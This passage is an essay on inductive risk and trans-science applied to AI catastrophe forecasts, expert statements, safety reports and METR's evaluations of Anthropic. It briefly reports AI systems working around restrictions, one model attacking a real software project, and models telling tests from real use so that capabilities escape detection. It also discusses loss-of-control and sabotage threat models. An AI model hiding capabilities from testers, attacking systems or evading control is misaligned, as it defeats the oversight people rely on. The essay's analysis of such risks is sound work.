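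Jeffrey's advice partly suits AI, because an estimate of catastrophe has many users, from insurers to parliaments, and no single verdict of "safe" or "dangerous" could serve them all. But his advice works best when the evidence fixes the probability fairly closely, and the AI experts in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely. An adviser summarising their forecasts for a minister can give the median, the range or the highest figure that seems credible, and the minister may act differently on each. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that Rudner's critics found real faults in his argument, but concludes that, for practical reasons like these, scientists who advise governments cannot avoid value judgements.

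### Doubtful cases inside research

Jeffrey assumed that scientists could report a probability before anyone had to make value judgements. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argues that scientists face inductive risk much earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her best example is a set of rat liver slides.

In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical, led by Richard Kociba, published a two-year study of rats dosed with dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists have counted the tumours on the same slides of female livers three times, with three different results. The original team made the first count, an expert working for the US Environmental Protection Agency made the second in 1980, and a seven-member panel paid for by the paper industry made the third in 1990. Even with new standards for classifying abnormal tissue, the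 panel disagreed on some slides and settled them by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the panel's count.

A pathologist who counts every borderline slide as cancer will make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and industry may pay for unnecessary controls. Counting none of them will make dioxin look safer than it is, which may harm public health. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, but in this study the higher doses had visibly poisoned the livers, so pathologists could tell which rats had received them. Using more rats would reduce both kinds of error, but a study of 200 would cost about $3 million.

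Douglas argues that values may help scientists decide what to do with a slide when the evidence is inconclusive, but that they have no place in the argument for what is true. Her answer to Jeffrey is that an official who receives only the final cancer rate cannot see or reverse these decisions.

Pathologists could partly meet Jeffrey's ideal by reporting the borderline slides separately, so that officials could see both totals, but they would still have to decide which slides were borderline. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that Brian MacGillivray has defeated some versions of the argument from inductive risk, but maintain that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

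Tests of AI systems produce many borderline cases. Somebody has to decide whether an ambiguous answer counts as hostile, or whether a model that worked around a restriction had misunderstood it. In its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no, which made the model look less dangerous. A reader who saw only the total could not have known about that choice.

### The probability at which a precaution is worth its cost

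Jeffrey recommended choosing the action with the best expected result, and his method shows how much the decision about AI depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Suppose that a precaution costs F lives whether or not a catastrophe is coming, for example because it delays new medicines. F is then the cost of a false alarm. A catastrophe that nobody prevents costs M lives. If p is the probability of catastrophe without the precaution, and e is the fraction of that risk which the precaution removes, it saves p × e × M lives on average. It is worth its cost when

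p > F / (e × M)

The costs in this table are invented, and it assumes that the precaution always works (e = 1).

| Cost of a false alarm | Threshold if the catastrophe kills 800 million | Threshold if it kills all 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million lives | 0.125% | 0.0125% |
| 10 million lives | 1.25% | 0.125% |
| 100 million lives | 12.5% | 1.25% |

The thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, about as much as Hinton's and LeCun's estimates do. We therefore can't tell whether two people will agree about what to do just from knowing that their credences are the same or very different.

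In the tournament, the median expert gave a 12 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13 percent. If a false alarm leads to 10 million deaths and the precaution always works, the precaution is worth taking when the chance of catastrophe is above 1.25 percent, so both groups should favour it. If the precaution removes only half the risk, the threshold doubles to 2.5 percent and only the experts should favour it. If it removes a tenth, the threshold is 12.5 percent and neither group should. Whether the precaution works matters as much here as how likely the catastrophe is, but the surveys covered it much less.

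The formula counts only the lives of people now alive. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than eight billion deaths, because it also prevents all future generations, will use a larger M and get a lower threshold. Someone who thinks that restricting people's freedom is a serious harm in itself, as Narayanan and Kapoor seem to, will use a larger F. The threshold also depends on the precaution. Requiring outside tests of new models is far less burdensome than banning them for a decade, so it can be worthwhile at a much lower probability.

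### Price's principle

The philosopher Huw Price turned this asymmetry into a slogan, *Big Bang, Low Bar*: the more damage something could do, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He points out that institutions already work this way. Emergency doctors treat many patients for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite kind of error and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

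He gives the space shuttle *Challenger* as a warning. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers argued for hours that freezing weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and the engineers' own managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

Price suggests a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI, based on airlines, which have about one serious accident in 10 million flights. The equivalent of a flight is unclear, and could be a year, a new model or the whole development of AI. A risk of one in 10 million to eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. That would justify a good deal of research and testing, but not a precaution that caused millions of deaths, unless future generations count for a great deal.

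So the principle is strongest as a rule about which risks deserve attention. Studying a risk takes few resources, so even a low probability is enough to justify it. The principle is weaker as an argument for drastic measures, because acting on a false alarm could also do great harm. Price considers the related worry that the principle would forbid almost anything if somebody claimed a big enough disaster. He replies that we have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. His reply is fair as long as the experts' estimates deserve some trust, but the surveys so far give only limited grounds for trusting them.

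### Extraordinary claims

Sceptics often answer with a different slogan, made famous by the astronomer Carl Sagan: extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The idea has a precise form in probability theory. A person's odds on a claim after seeing the evidence equal their earlier odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Strength here is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who starts at one in a million needs evidence with a strength of about 10,000 to reach 1 percent, and about a million to reach even odds.

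This is compatible with Price's principle, which is about when to act, because Sagan's slogan only concerns what to believe. The lowest threshold in the table for acting to prevent extinction is 0.0125 percent. The person who starts with a probability of one in a million would reach that threshold with evidence of strength 125, and would still be almost certain that no extinction was coming.

The sceptics are right that a disaster does not become more likely because it would be terrible. People who worry about AI should justify their probability estimates as well as their concern. But the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence helps only if the claim is extraordinary to begin with. That depends on the reference class one starts from, and one cannot use the slogan to decide which class is right.

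### Unfalsifiable, or not yet testable

A more damaging charge is that no evidence could count against the danger. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed articles on AI as an existential risk. They judged that these futures "can neither be proven or disproven", and that one can only ask how plausible they are. That judgement fits some of the articles. One assumes that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality, and it is hard to think of a test for that. But the review covered only articles that two academic databases listed in September 2024, and Bareis, Ackerl and Heil note that most of the debate takes place elsewhere. Their search also predates most of the experiments on how AI systems behave when they have a chance to do harm.

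A claim is unfalsifiable, in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, if no possible observation would contradict it. "AI will kill everyone by 2100" is falsifiable, because people being alive in 2101 would contradict it, but nobody can wait that long to make policy. "AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone by 2100" is harder to refute, since people would probably survive even if it were correct. LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01 percent is hard to refute for the same reason, so this difficulty gives no reason to prefer the lower number.

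Other claims about AI were untestable only for a while. In 2019, no one could test whether an AI system might attack a real software project, as Claude Mythos 5 did in 2026. Calling that claim unfalsifiable in 2019 would have been a mistake, because all that was missing was the equipment to test it.

The charge does apply to some ways of arguing. Suppose a person treats misbehaviour in a test as proof that a system is dangerous, and good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. No result could then change that person's mind, and the laws of probability rule this combination out. Say there is a 20 percent chance that a system is dangerous, that a dangerous system would misbehave in the test 30 percent of the time and hide its aims otherwise, and that a safe one would misbehave by accident 5 percent of the time. If the system misbehaves, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 60 percent.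 If it behaves well, the chance falls to

0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 15.6 percent

Because the system may be hiding its aims, good behaviour is only weak evidence of safety, but it is still evidence. Anyone who claims that a dangerous system would behave better in tests than a safe one must also count misbehaviour as evidence of safety. Likewise, a sceptic who dismisses every failure as an artefact of the test cannot count a clean test as evidence of safety.

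### Three critics of the line

The philosophers of inductive risk found values inside ordinary research. Another group of critics looked at what people do with the word "trans-science".

*Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (Jasanoff, 1987) examines how American agencies make rules about health and the environment. Opponents of a rule expose weaknesses in the science behind it, and the agency then has to rebuild a plausible scientific case for the rule. Jasanoff argues that people in these disputes use the label "trans-science" to claim authority, because scientists get to answer questions that count as science, while officials answer those that count as trans-science or policy. An AI company might call the safety of its new model a technical matter for its own researchers, while a legislator who wanted a say would have good reason to call it trans-scientific.

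The analysis can also be applied to Weinberg, who as head of a nuclear laboratory had a stake in who got to speak about radiation. *Trans-science as a Vocation* recounts that he wrote when reformers were trying to give citizens a larger part in decisions.

Jasanoff draws a stronger conclusion in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, arguing that advisers and officials create the boundary between science and policy in the process of giving advice. In *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (1993), she writes that molecular biologists, toxicologists and epidemiologists may sincerely disagree about what counts as a well-controlled experiment. Where the facts are uncertain and the stakes are high, their readings of the data also reflect which kind of error they are more willing to tolerate, which is an example of inductive risk observed in real committees.

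Majone (1983), in *The Logic of Standard-Setting*, placed safety standards between science and policy. Soviet toxicologists treated any detectable change in an animal's normal responses as a threat to health, and officially aimed at zero exposure. Western toxicologists accepted such changes as long as the body's defences could cope. Majone thought neither view contradicted known biology, but they led to very different limits. Even within the Western approach, the curve chosen to extrapolate from high doses to low ones could change the "virtually safe" dose more than 100,000-fold. Regulators nevertheless gave their decisions "a cloak of scientific respectability". Because no one could show scientifically that a limit was correct, Majone wanted people to judge it by how the regulators had reached it. He later used Weinberg's term in the title of an article, *Science and Trans-Science in Standard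 Setting* (1984).

Wagner (1995), in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, argued that agencies exaggerate how much science contributes to their limits on toxic substances, and so avoid having to defend the underlying policy choices. If an agency picks one of several plausible dose-response curves, decides that a one in a million risk is acceptable and then announces that science has found the safe dose, it has hidden two choices from the people they affect. In *The Reverse Science Charade*, Conrad (2003), a lawyer for the American chemical industry's trade association, called Wagner's article one of the decade's most significant on environmental regulation. His own title points to the opposite fault, since an agency could also call something a policy choice when there is evidence that would settle it.

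### What remains of the line

Wagner's criticism depends on something like Weinberg's line, because an agency can pass off policy as science only if the two differ. Jasanoff's criticism does not need such a line, and if advisers create the boundary as they go, it is hard to say that anyone has put it in the wrong place.

Weinberg called the border between science and trans-science elusive, but it can be hard to locate and still exist. The best evidence for his view is the arithmetic of the mouse experiment, since the industry, its opponents and the regulator would all calculate the same number of mice for a given confidence level. The experiment remains infeasible even if people exploit the word "trans-scientific".

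He does have to give up the idea that only the trans-scientific side involves values. The clear cases on each side differ in how much values affect the answer. The dioxin study contains examples of both. Whichever count of the slides one uses, rats given the two higher doses had significantly more tumours, so a person who feared overregulation and one who feared cancer should both have accepted that high doses were harmful. At the lowest dose there was no significant increase. But with only 50 rats in the group, an extra risk of 1 percent would have produced half a tumour on average, which nobody would have noticed. A scientist's answer to whether dioxin has a safe dose therefore depended on which background assumption they adopted, and Douglas argues that the consequences of being wrong are a legitimate reason for choosing one.

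This suggests a practical test, which counts a question as scientific if the evidence would force people who fear opposite mistakes to give the same answer. The question of whether AI systems can do much longer tasks now than in 2019 passes easily, but the question of how probable an AI catastrophe is does not, at least for now. Some questions fall in between, as Weinberg expected, and more evidence can move a question from one side to the other.

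### Two misuses in the AI debate

Some people dismiss the question of AI catastrophe by calling it unscientific. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with "actual risks". A week later *The Washington Post* described existential risk from AI as "a purely hypothetical risk". Price objects that *Nature* had not assembled the expertise to reject the concerns of leading scientists. By separating these dangers from "actual risks", the editors also put the authority of a scientific journal behind a position on a question of fact.

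*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". "Speculative" is fair, but evidence too thin to support a high probability does not obviously support a very low one either. Huang's complaint that Hinton's 10 percent estimate is not based on science has the same limit, because it removes a reason to believe the estimate without giving a reason to believe the probability is zero.

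The *Nature* editorial also argued that talk of doomsday encourages investment and distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such talk had caused the investment, and thought ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so they are not neutral. Even if the editors were right about the distraction, that would be a reason to talk less about extinction, but not evidence about how likely it is.

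Others present a judgement as if it were a finding. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract guests' arguments from a popular podcast. In its summary, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent AI to a perpetual motion machine. Physicists know that such a machine is impossible because it would break laws they have tested for well over a century, but nobody has a tested law about controlling AI. Yampolskiy's other reasons, such as the difficulty of keeping complex software free of bugs indefinitely, support the claim that nobody can guarantee safety forever, but they do not show that control will fail. The comparison makes his conclusion sound much better established than it is.

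LeCun's argument on the same podcast has a similar weakness. One premise is that countermeasures have appeared after every technological breakthrough in history. Even if that is true, any claim that they would appear in time against a system more capable than its makers is a forecast.

Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. Both LeCun and Yampolskiy treat extinction as unacceptable. If this holds beyond one podcast, different values explain little of the gap between optimists' and pessimists' predictions. But the researchers could analyse only what people said, and speakers left 42.5 percent of their value premises unstated, a larger share than for any other kind of premise. Speakers also make a value judgement when they decide how much evidence they want before believing in a danger, and that judgement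 would rarely appear in a transcript as a premise.

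## What scientists may claim about AI catastrophe

Ministers and journalists usually want to know more about AI catastrophe than any scientist can show. Weinberg faced the same demand about radiation and reactors, and his 1972 essay describes scientists' duties to the public in such debates.

He thought their most important job is to make clear where science ends and trans-science begins. This is hard because experts disagree about how far their expertise reaches, and many dislike admitting that it has limits. He believed that if both camps in the radiation dispute had admitted those limits at the outset, people could have started with the moral question of how much risk it is right to impose on a power station's neighbours.

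Scientists should also bring some order to the debate. An engineer who can't say whether all of a reactor's safety rods could fail at once still knows what would happen if they did, and can correct anyone who gets that wrong. Weinberg wanted scientists with opposing politics to confront one another in public, but only if they kept to scientific standards. He quoted the journalist Robert Bartley, who had asked why people should not leave all questions to politicians if all questions are political.

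In trans-science, he added, a witness's credibility is "at least as important as competence". By credibility he meant whether witnesses tell the whole truth as they see it, which lawyers try to establish by cross-examination. Scientists normally care more about competence, because they can check each other's results. If a chemist misreports a melting point, another chemist can measure it again. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction by repeating an experiment, so listeners depend much more on the speaker to be frank about what they believe and how little evidence supports it.

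Weinberg defined trans-scientific questions as questions of fact, but described such testimony as opinion, not fact. The two are compatible if the question has a factual answer but a witness can only offer an opinion about it. The witness still needs to be competent, because a frank opinion from someone who knows nothing about AI is of little use. Frankness is hard for people with a position or status to protect, which can include an AI scientist who owns shares in a company or has built a reputation on years of warnings.

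### Five kinds of claim

The limits of science are easier to identify when speakers make clear what kind of claim they are making. The sentence "there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone" gives no date and doesn't indicate whether the speaker measured, calculated or guessed the figure, though it sounds like a weather forecast.

| Kind of claim | What the speaker needs | The sentence, rewritten |
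|---|---|---|
| Measured result | Data, a margin of error and a method that others can repeat | "Nobody has measured this. What we do know is that more than a third of AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction." |
| Conditional claim about a mechanism | Every condition stated, and evidence that the outcome would follow from them | "If companies build AI systems that can outwit us, and some of those systems have aims that conflict with our survival, they could kill everyone." |
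| Bound | The number of observations, a confidence level, and a reason to think the observed cases resemble the one in question | "Nothing observed so far rules out a 10 percent chance by 2100, or a far smaller one." |
| Credence | A defined event, a date, reasons, and an admission that the number is a judgement | "I'd put the chance that AI leaves nobody alive by 2100 at about 10 percent. I didn't calculate that, and some colleagues who know as much as I do would say less than 0.01 percent." |
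| Recommendation | The costs of acting and of not acting, the values used to weigh them, and any personal interest | "I think 10 percent is far too high, so governments should require outside tests of new models, even if that delays useful products. I own shares in an AI company." |

The 10 percent figure is about AI only in the credence and in the recommendation based on it, while in the measured result it is about researchers' opinions.

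A speaker can make a conditional claim almost certainly true by assuming everything in dispute, such as that an AI system can kill everyone, tries to and meets no resistance. Nobody learns anything from such a claim, so a useful one must assume less. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-wrote, argues that if companies build the general AI they say they intend to build, there are "difficult-to-dismiss scenarios" in which humanity's whole future is in danger. The paper separates how bad the outcome would be from how likely it is, and acknowledges that opinions on the likelihood vary. Its claim is somewhat informative because companies are openly trying to meet the condition. But calling the scenarios difficult to dismiss is a judgement, so part of the claim is a credence.

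The bound is weak because so little time has passed. Suppose that the 10 percent is spread evenly over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100. The yearly chance p then satisfies

(1 − p)⁷⁴ = 0.9, and therefore p ≈ 0.0014

or about one in 700. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 2,100 years of survival to rule out so small a yearly chance at 95 percent confidence. Survival so far is equally compatible with a chance of one in a million. A sceptic therefore can't use the record to refute the 10 percent, and a worried scientist can't use it as support.

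A credence requires more candour than the other four kinds of claim, though less evidence. Hinton showed some candour when he conceded that nobody knows how to make a reasonable estimate. Speakers could also say how firmly they hold their number. Someone whose estimate of 10 percent might easily become 2 or 30 percent after a week's reading should say so, because listeners will otherwise assume the estimate is more stable than it is.

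### Public statements by AI scientists

The most thorough joint statement is a series of reports that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Over 100 experts contributed to the latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which Bengio chaired, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Its executive summary gives no probability that this will happen. Its introduction does much of what Weinberg asked of scientists by explaining how the evidence differs between dangers. The evidence is now robust for some, such as harm from AI-generated media, but for others, particularly dangers from future systems, it comes from modelling, laboratory studies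 and theory.

Bengio and colleagues also make no policy recommendations. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. This is the problem of inductive risk, and they leave the choice between the two errors to governments.

Leaving out a number probably made it easier for people who disagree about the numbers to work on the same text. The senior advisers included Hinton and Narayanan, who thinks such probabilities are too unreliable for policy. Narayanan's co-author Kapoor was in the writing group.

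Earlier editions were more explicit about the disagreement. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious", and warned that expert opinion can offer guidance but cannot replace research. The January 2025 edition reported that some experts thought a loss of control within the next several years implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but considered it severe enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition again describes experts' views as varying widely, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. These descriptions are accurate but don't include how many experts hold each view, so a minister can pick the view that suits the government.

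The 2026 summary is least careful when it reassures readers, stating without qualification that current systems "lack the capabilities" to pose a risk of loss of control. But it also reports that models have become better at telling tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. If tests can miss such capabilities, researchers can at most make a limited claim, such as "tests published before December 2025 did not find capabilities of this kind". The claim should include the date because AI changes so quickly. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project five months after the report came out. That attack doesn't prove that a system could escape control permanently, but readers in August needed to know that the reassurance was about older models.

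In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised the best-known statement on AI catastrophe, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records that several hundred AI researchers and developers signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement is a recommendation and gives no probability or mechanism, so someone who put the risk at 1 percent and someone who put it at 50 percent could both sign it. The interim report points out that it does not mention loss of control either, so some signers may have been thinking of engineered viruses. The signatures are good evidence that many well-informed people think the risk is worth acting on, but hardly any evidence of how large it is.

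*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, makes a more specific recommendation. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers are competent to judge how fast their own work is moving. Their request is also more likely to be sincere because it could slow the industry that pays them, although a slower pace might also protect the leading companies from rivals. But outsiders would have to give weight to the signers' judgment without seeing most of the evidence they work with every day, because it is confidential.

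### Could scientists agree that superintelligence is safe?

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. The first condition would give scientists something close to a veto on a question that may be trans-scientific.

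If the question stays trans-scientific, nobody can meet the condition with evidence, and the ban becomes permanent. Some signers may accept that because they think nobody should build a superintelligent system while nobody can show that it is safe. That is a coherent view about who bears the burden of proof, but it is a view about values, and they should present it as one. Readers might otherwise suppose that the ban is a short delay while researchers finish their work.

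The condition could also be met too easily, because scientists could reach a consensus without any new evidence, for instance if the doubters left the field. The statement also leaves "safely" undefined. No experiment can show that the risk is zero, so scientists would have to agree that it is below some level, and choosing that level is another value judgement.

Physicists broadly agreed that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, so scientific consensus about catastrophe is possible. They could base their agreement on tested theory and a natural experiment. AI researchers have neither, and they currently agree on much less. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) records agreement about what to study, but it reports "a lack of expert consensus" on the likelihood of losing control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)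 again lists loss-of-control risk among the subjects that need research, along with secure facilities for testing models.

A consensus about one system is more realistic. The January 2025 safety report found broad agreement that AI at the time could not cause a loss of control, though its experts disagreed about the next several years. Scientists might also agree on which tests the next model has to pass, whether it has passed them, and what result would be a reason to stop. Science can answer those questions for a model not much stronger than the last, so a government could lift a ban one step at a time.

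The weakness of this approach is that small risks add up. If scientists agree at each of 20 steps that the chance of catastrophe is no more than 1 percent, and it really is 1 percent each time, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere along the way is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent

Few people who approved each step would have approved the whole series at its combined risk. A consensus reached step by step therefore also needs a limit on total risk. The early tests would also be unreliable evidence about the systems involved in later steps.

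### Evidence that peers cannot inspect

Even a claim about a single company's models can be hard to check. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, it could publish its main conclusions freely, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the purpose was to hold back confidential details that might help rival companies move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some of the redacted evidence was hard to describe without revealing it.

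METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four companies including Anthropic, identified every instance where redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Only the people who saw the evidence behind the November conclusions could examine the measurements in it. Everyone else has to rely on their testimony, and its value depends on Weinberg's two qualities, competence and credibility. In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that outside scientists will have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. They should be able to read the evidence and disagree. Even allowing for the redactions she expected, the November assessment fell far short of that standard.

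An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on trust when the evidence is hidden. Suppose that an outsider thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI has greatly sped up a company's research. An evaluator reports that it has. If the evaluator would report this 90 percent of the time when it is true and 20 percent of the time when it is false, the outsider's credence should rise to

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66 percent

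If the evaluator would make the same report 60 percent of the time even when it is false, whether through bias or poor judgement, the credence should rise only to 39 percent. Someone who can read the evidence does not need to guess these rates.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) bases trust in evaluators on expertise and independence, which correspond closely to Weinberg's competence and credibility. To be independent, evaluators should not, for example, hold equity in the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR fails the test of independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time.

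These are good reasons to want other evaluators as well, but METR's conduct counts somewhat in its favour. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) publicly contradicted the company. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's staff also seem to have changed their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that they had not expected a substantial acceleration. A finding that evaluators did not expect is more believable than one they predicted, because it is less likely to come from wishful reading of the data.

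Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot treat redacted passages as support for any view.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report in November. Pip White, who runs the company's British and Irish business, refused in a letter of December 4. White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, but called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to refuse to show it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11 and said the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies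 put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument is strong, but members of a parliamentary committee would need technical advisers to learn much from the data. The closest thing to peer review would be for a second team to read the same evidence and write down its conclusions before comparing them with METR's. If the two teams disagreed, outsiders would learn that the evidence was less clear than either team had thought. Agreement would reassure outsiders about METR's judgement, though less so if both teams came from the same social circle.

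### Reassurance

The same standards apply to people who say there is little to fear, so the claim that "AI is safe" needs as much rewriting as the claim that "AI will kill us." LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01 percent is a credence, just as Hinton's is. He too should define the event, give a date, explain his reasons and acknowledge that he did not measure the probability.

Reassurance can also do harm. Weinberg recounts that Soviet engineers built pressurised water reactors without containment shells for years because they insisted that an accident serious enough to need one was not credible. They also thought a shell would not help if the accident were bad enough. They were confidently answering a trans-scientific question and designing reactors around their answer. They later changed their minds and added the shells.

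AI companies publish more careful reassurances, but these also have gaps. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by two named models "very low but not negligible". Naming the models makes the claim far easier to examine than a statement about AI in general. But the phrase contains no number, so one reader may take it to mean one in a thousand and another one in a million. Anthropic also applied the claim to future models within a stated range, which made part of it a forecast.

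Anthropic's later case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk through automated research had another weakness besides the staff survey. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially without automating all of it. METR still thought the conclusion was right, but nobody should rely on a bad argument again just because its conclusion turned out to be right.

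In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks people to discuss the risks of AI soberly. He complains that sensational voices dominated worries about AI in 2023 and 2024, and he calls the belief that doom is inevitable false. This is defensible if he means that nobody can show doom to be inevitable. But he also writes that he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail, which is a personal credence, or perhaps a hope, from someone whose company builds the technology. His calm tone does not make it better supported than a frightened person's credence.

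### Silence, citizenship and warning

Some scientists think they should publicly claim only what they can show. People trust scientists because others have checked their results, and a scientist who uses that trust to promote a guess puts it at risk. Caveats also tend to disappear. Weinberg noticed that an unlikely accident "seems to acquire a plausibility" far beyond what cautious experts intended once the public discusses it. A scientist who tells a newspaper "perhaps 10 percent, but nobody really knows" can expect the headline to include only the number.

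But governments have to make decisions even if scientists say nothing, and if careful scientists stay silent, ministers will hear from less careful ones. People may also take silence as reassurance, since they expect experts to speak up about a serious danger. Scientists have a stronger case for withholding probabilities than for avoiding the subject altogether. The 2026 safety report's summary shows that they can describe a danger at length without estimating its probability.

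Others think scientists should speak freely, but as citizens. Weinberg wrote that scientists "have no monopoly on wisdom" in such matters. He quoted the political theorist Harold Laski, who held that when experts make judgements that go beyond the facts, they bring in values that have no special validity. Scientists can respect this by keeping the two roles separate, so readers can tell which is which. Bengio, for example, chaired a report that recommends no policy, and argued in a separate paper that the current course of AI development is dangerous.

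Scientists cannot easily set aside their titles when they speak as citizens, however. The 2023 statement made news because of who had signed it. Speaking only as a citizen may also be too modest. An AI researcher's opinion on whether a model could hide its abilities from testers is better informed than most people's, even if nobody can prove it right, but the same is not true of the researcher's opinion on how much risk humanity should accept. Scientists therefore have good reason to make recommendations as citizens, but they can reasonably present a credence as an expert's opinion, provided that nobody could mistake it for a finding.

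A third group believes that the people closest to the work have a duty to warn because they see a danger first. The group's best precedent comes from biology. In the early 1970s, researchers at Stanford and in San Francisco learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) recounts that some of their colleagues wrote to the heads of the American academies that "no hazard has yet been established" but that prudence required taking the possibility seriously. The biochemist Paul Berg then led a public call for scientists to put off certain experiments until they could hold a conference, and as far as anyone knows, they all did. Attendees at the conference, held in 1975 at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules that became the basis for regulation in much of the world.

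The biologists said plainly that they lacked evidence of danger, gave no probability of harm, and made a recommendation that mainly restricted their own research. If they had waited for proof of harm, the warning would have come too late to prevent it. AI researchers who call for a slowdown can make the same argument, but a slowdown would also hurt people outside the field, such as patients waiting for new drugs, who would have reason to ask for more evidence than Berg's colleagues did.

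People close to the work can also be mistaken about which dangers matter. About 150 molecular biologists, a few lawyers and one bioethicist attended the Asilomar conference. Sundaram reports that the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy, and that the historian Charles Weiner criticised the participants for treating the issue as a technical problem with a technical solution. The scientists may also have hoped to avoid stricter rules from outside. Similarly, an AI researcher may be the first to notice that a model deceives its testers, but has no such advantage in judging how a government or a rival company would respond.

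## How courts and governments decide without a scientific answer

Judges, legislators and regulators still have to rule on lawsuits, write laws and grant licences, however carefully scientists word their claims about AI. In 1972 Weinberg proposed a different way of deciding each of three kinds of question. Scientists should settle scientific questions by experiment and by criticising each other's work. Questions of fact that science cannot answer should go to an adversary procedure, a formal hearing in which opposing sides present and cross-examine witnesses before someone empowered to decide. Disagreements about values should go through the political process. For the supersonic airliner, this meant leaving the link between sunlight and skin cancer to scientists, holding hearings on the ozone layer, and letting politicians decide whether to build the aircraft.

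### Hearings and the public

Weinberg's model was the American procedure for licensing reactors. Before a company could build one, a board had to find "reasonable assurance" that the reactor would not endanger the public. Opponents could appear at the hearing and question the company's experts. The board could decide whether it was sufficiently assured without stating a probability.

Weinberg thought people exaggerate less at such hearings than in politics, because they know someone will question them. But he did not want hearings to settle questions that an experiment could answer, because lawyers are poor judges of scientific competence. Harold Green, a law professor, objected that the public's representatives usually know less than the applicant, and that the AEC's staff took the applicant's side. Weinberg replied that the staff had by then examined the application thoroughly, and that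 many applicants complained about how long this took. Both could be right, since officials who have spent months getting a design changed may well defend the result.

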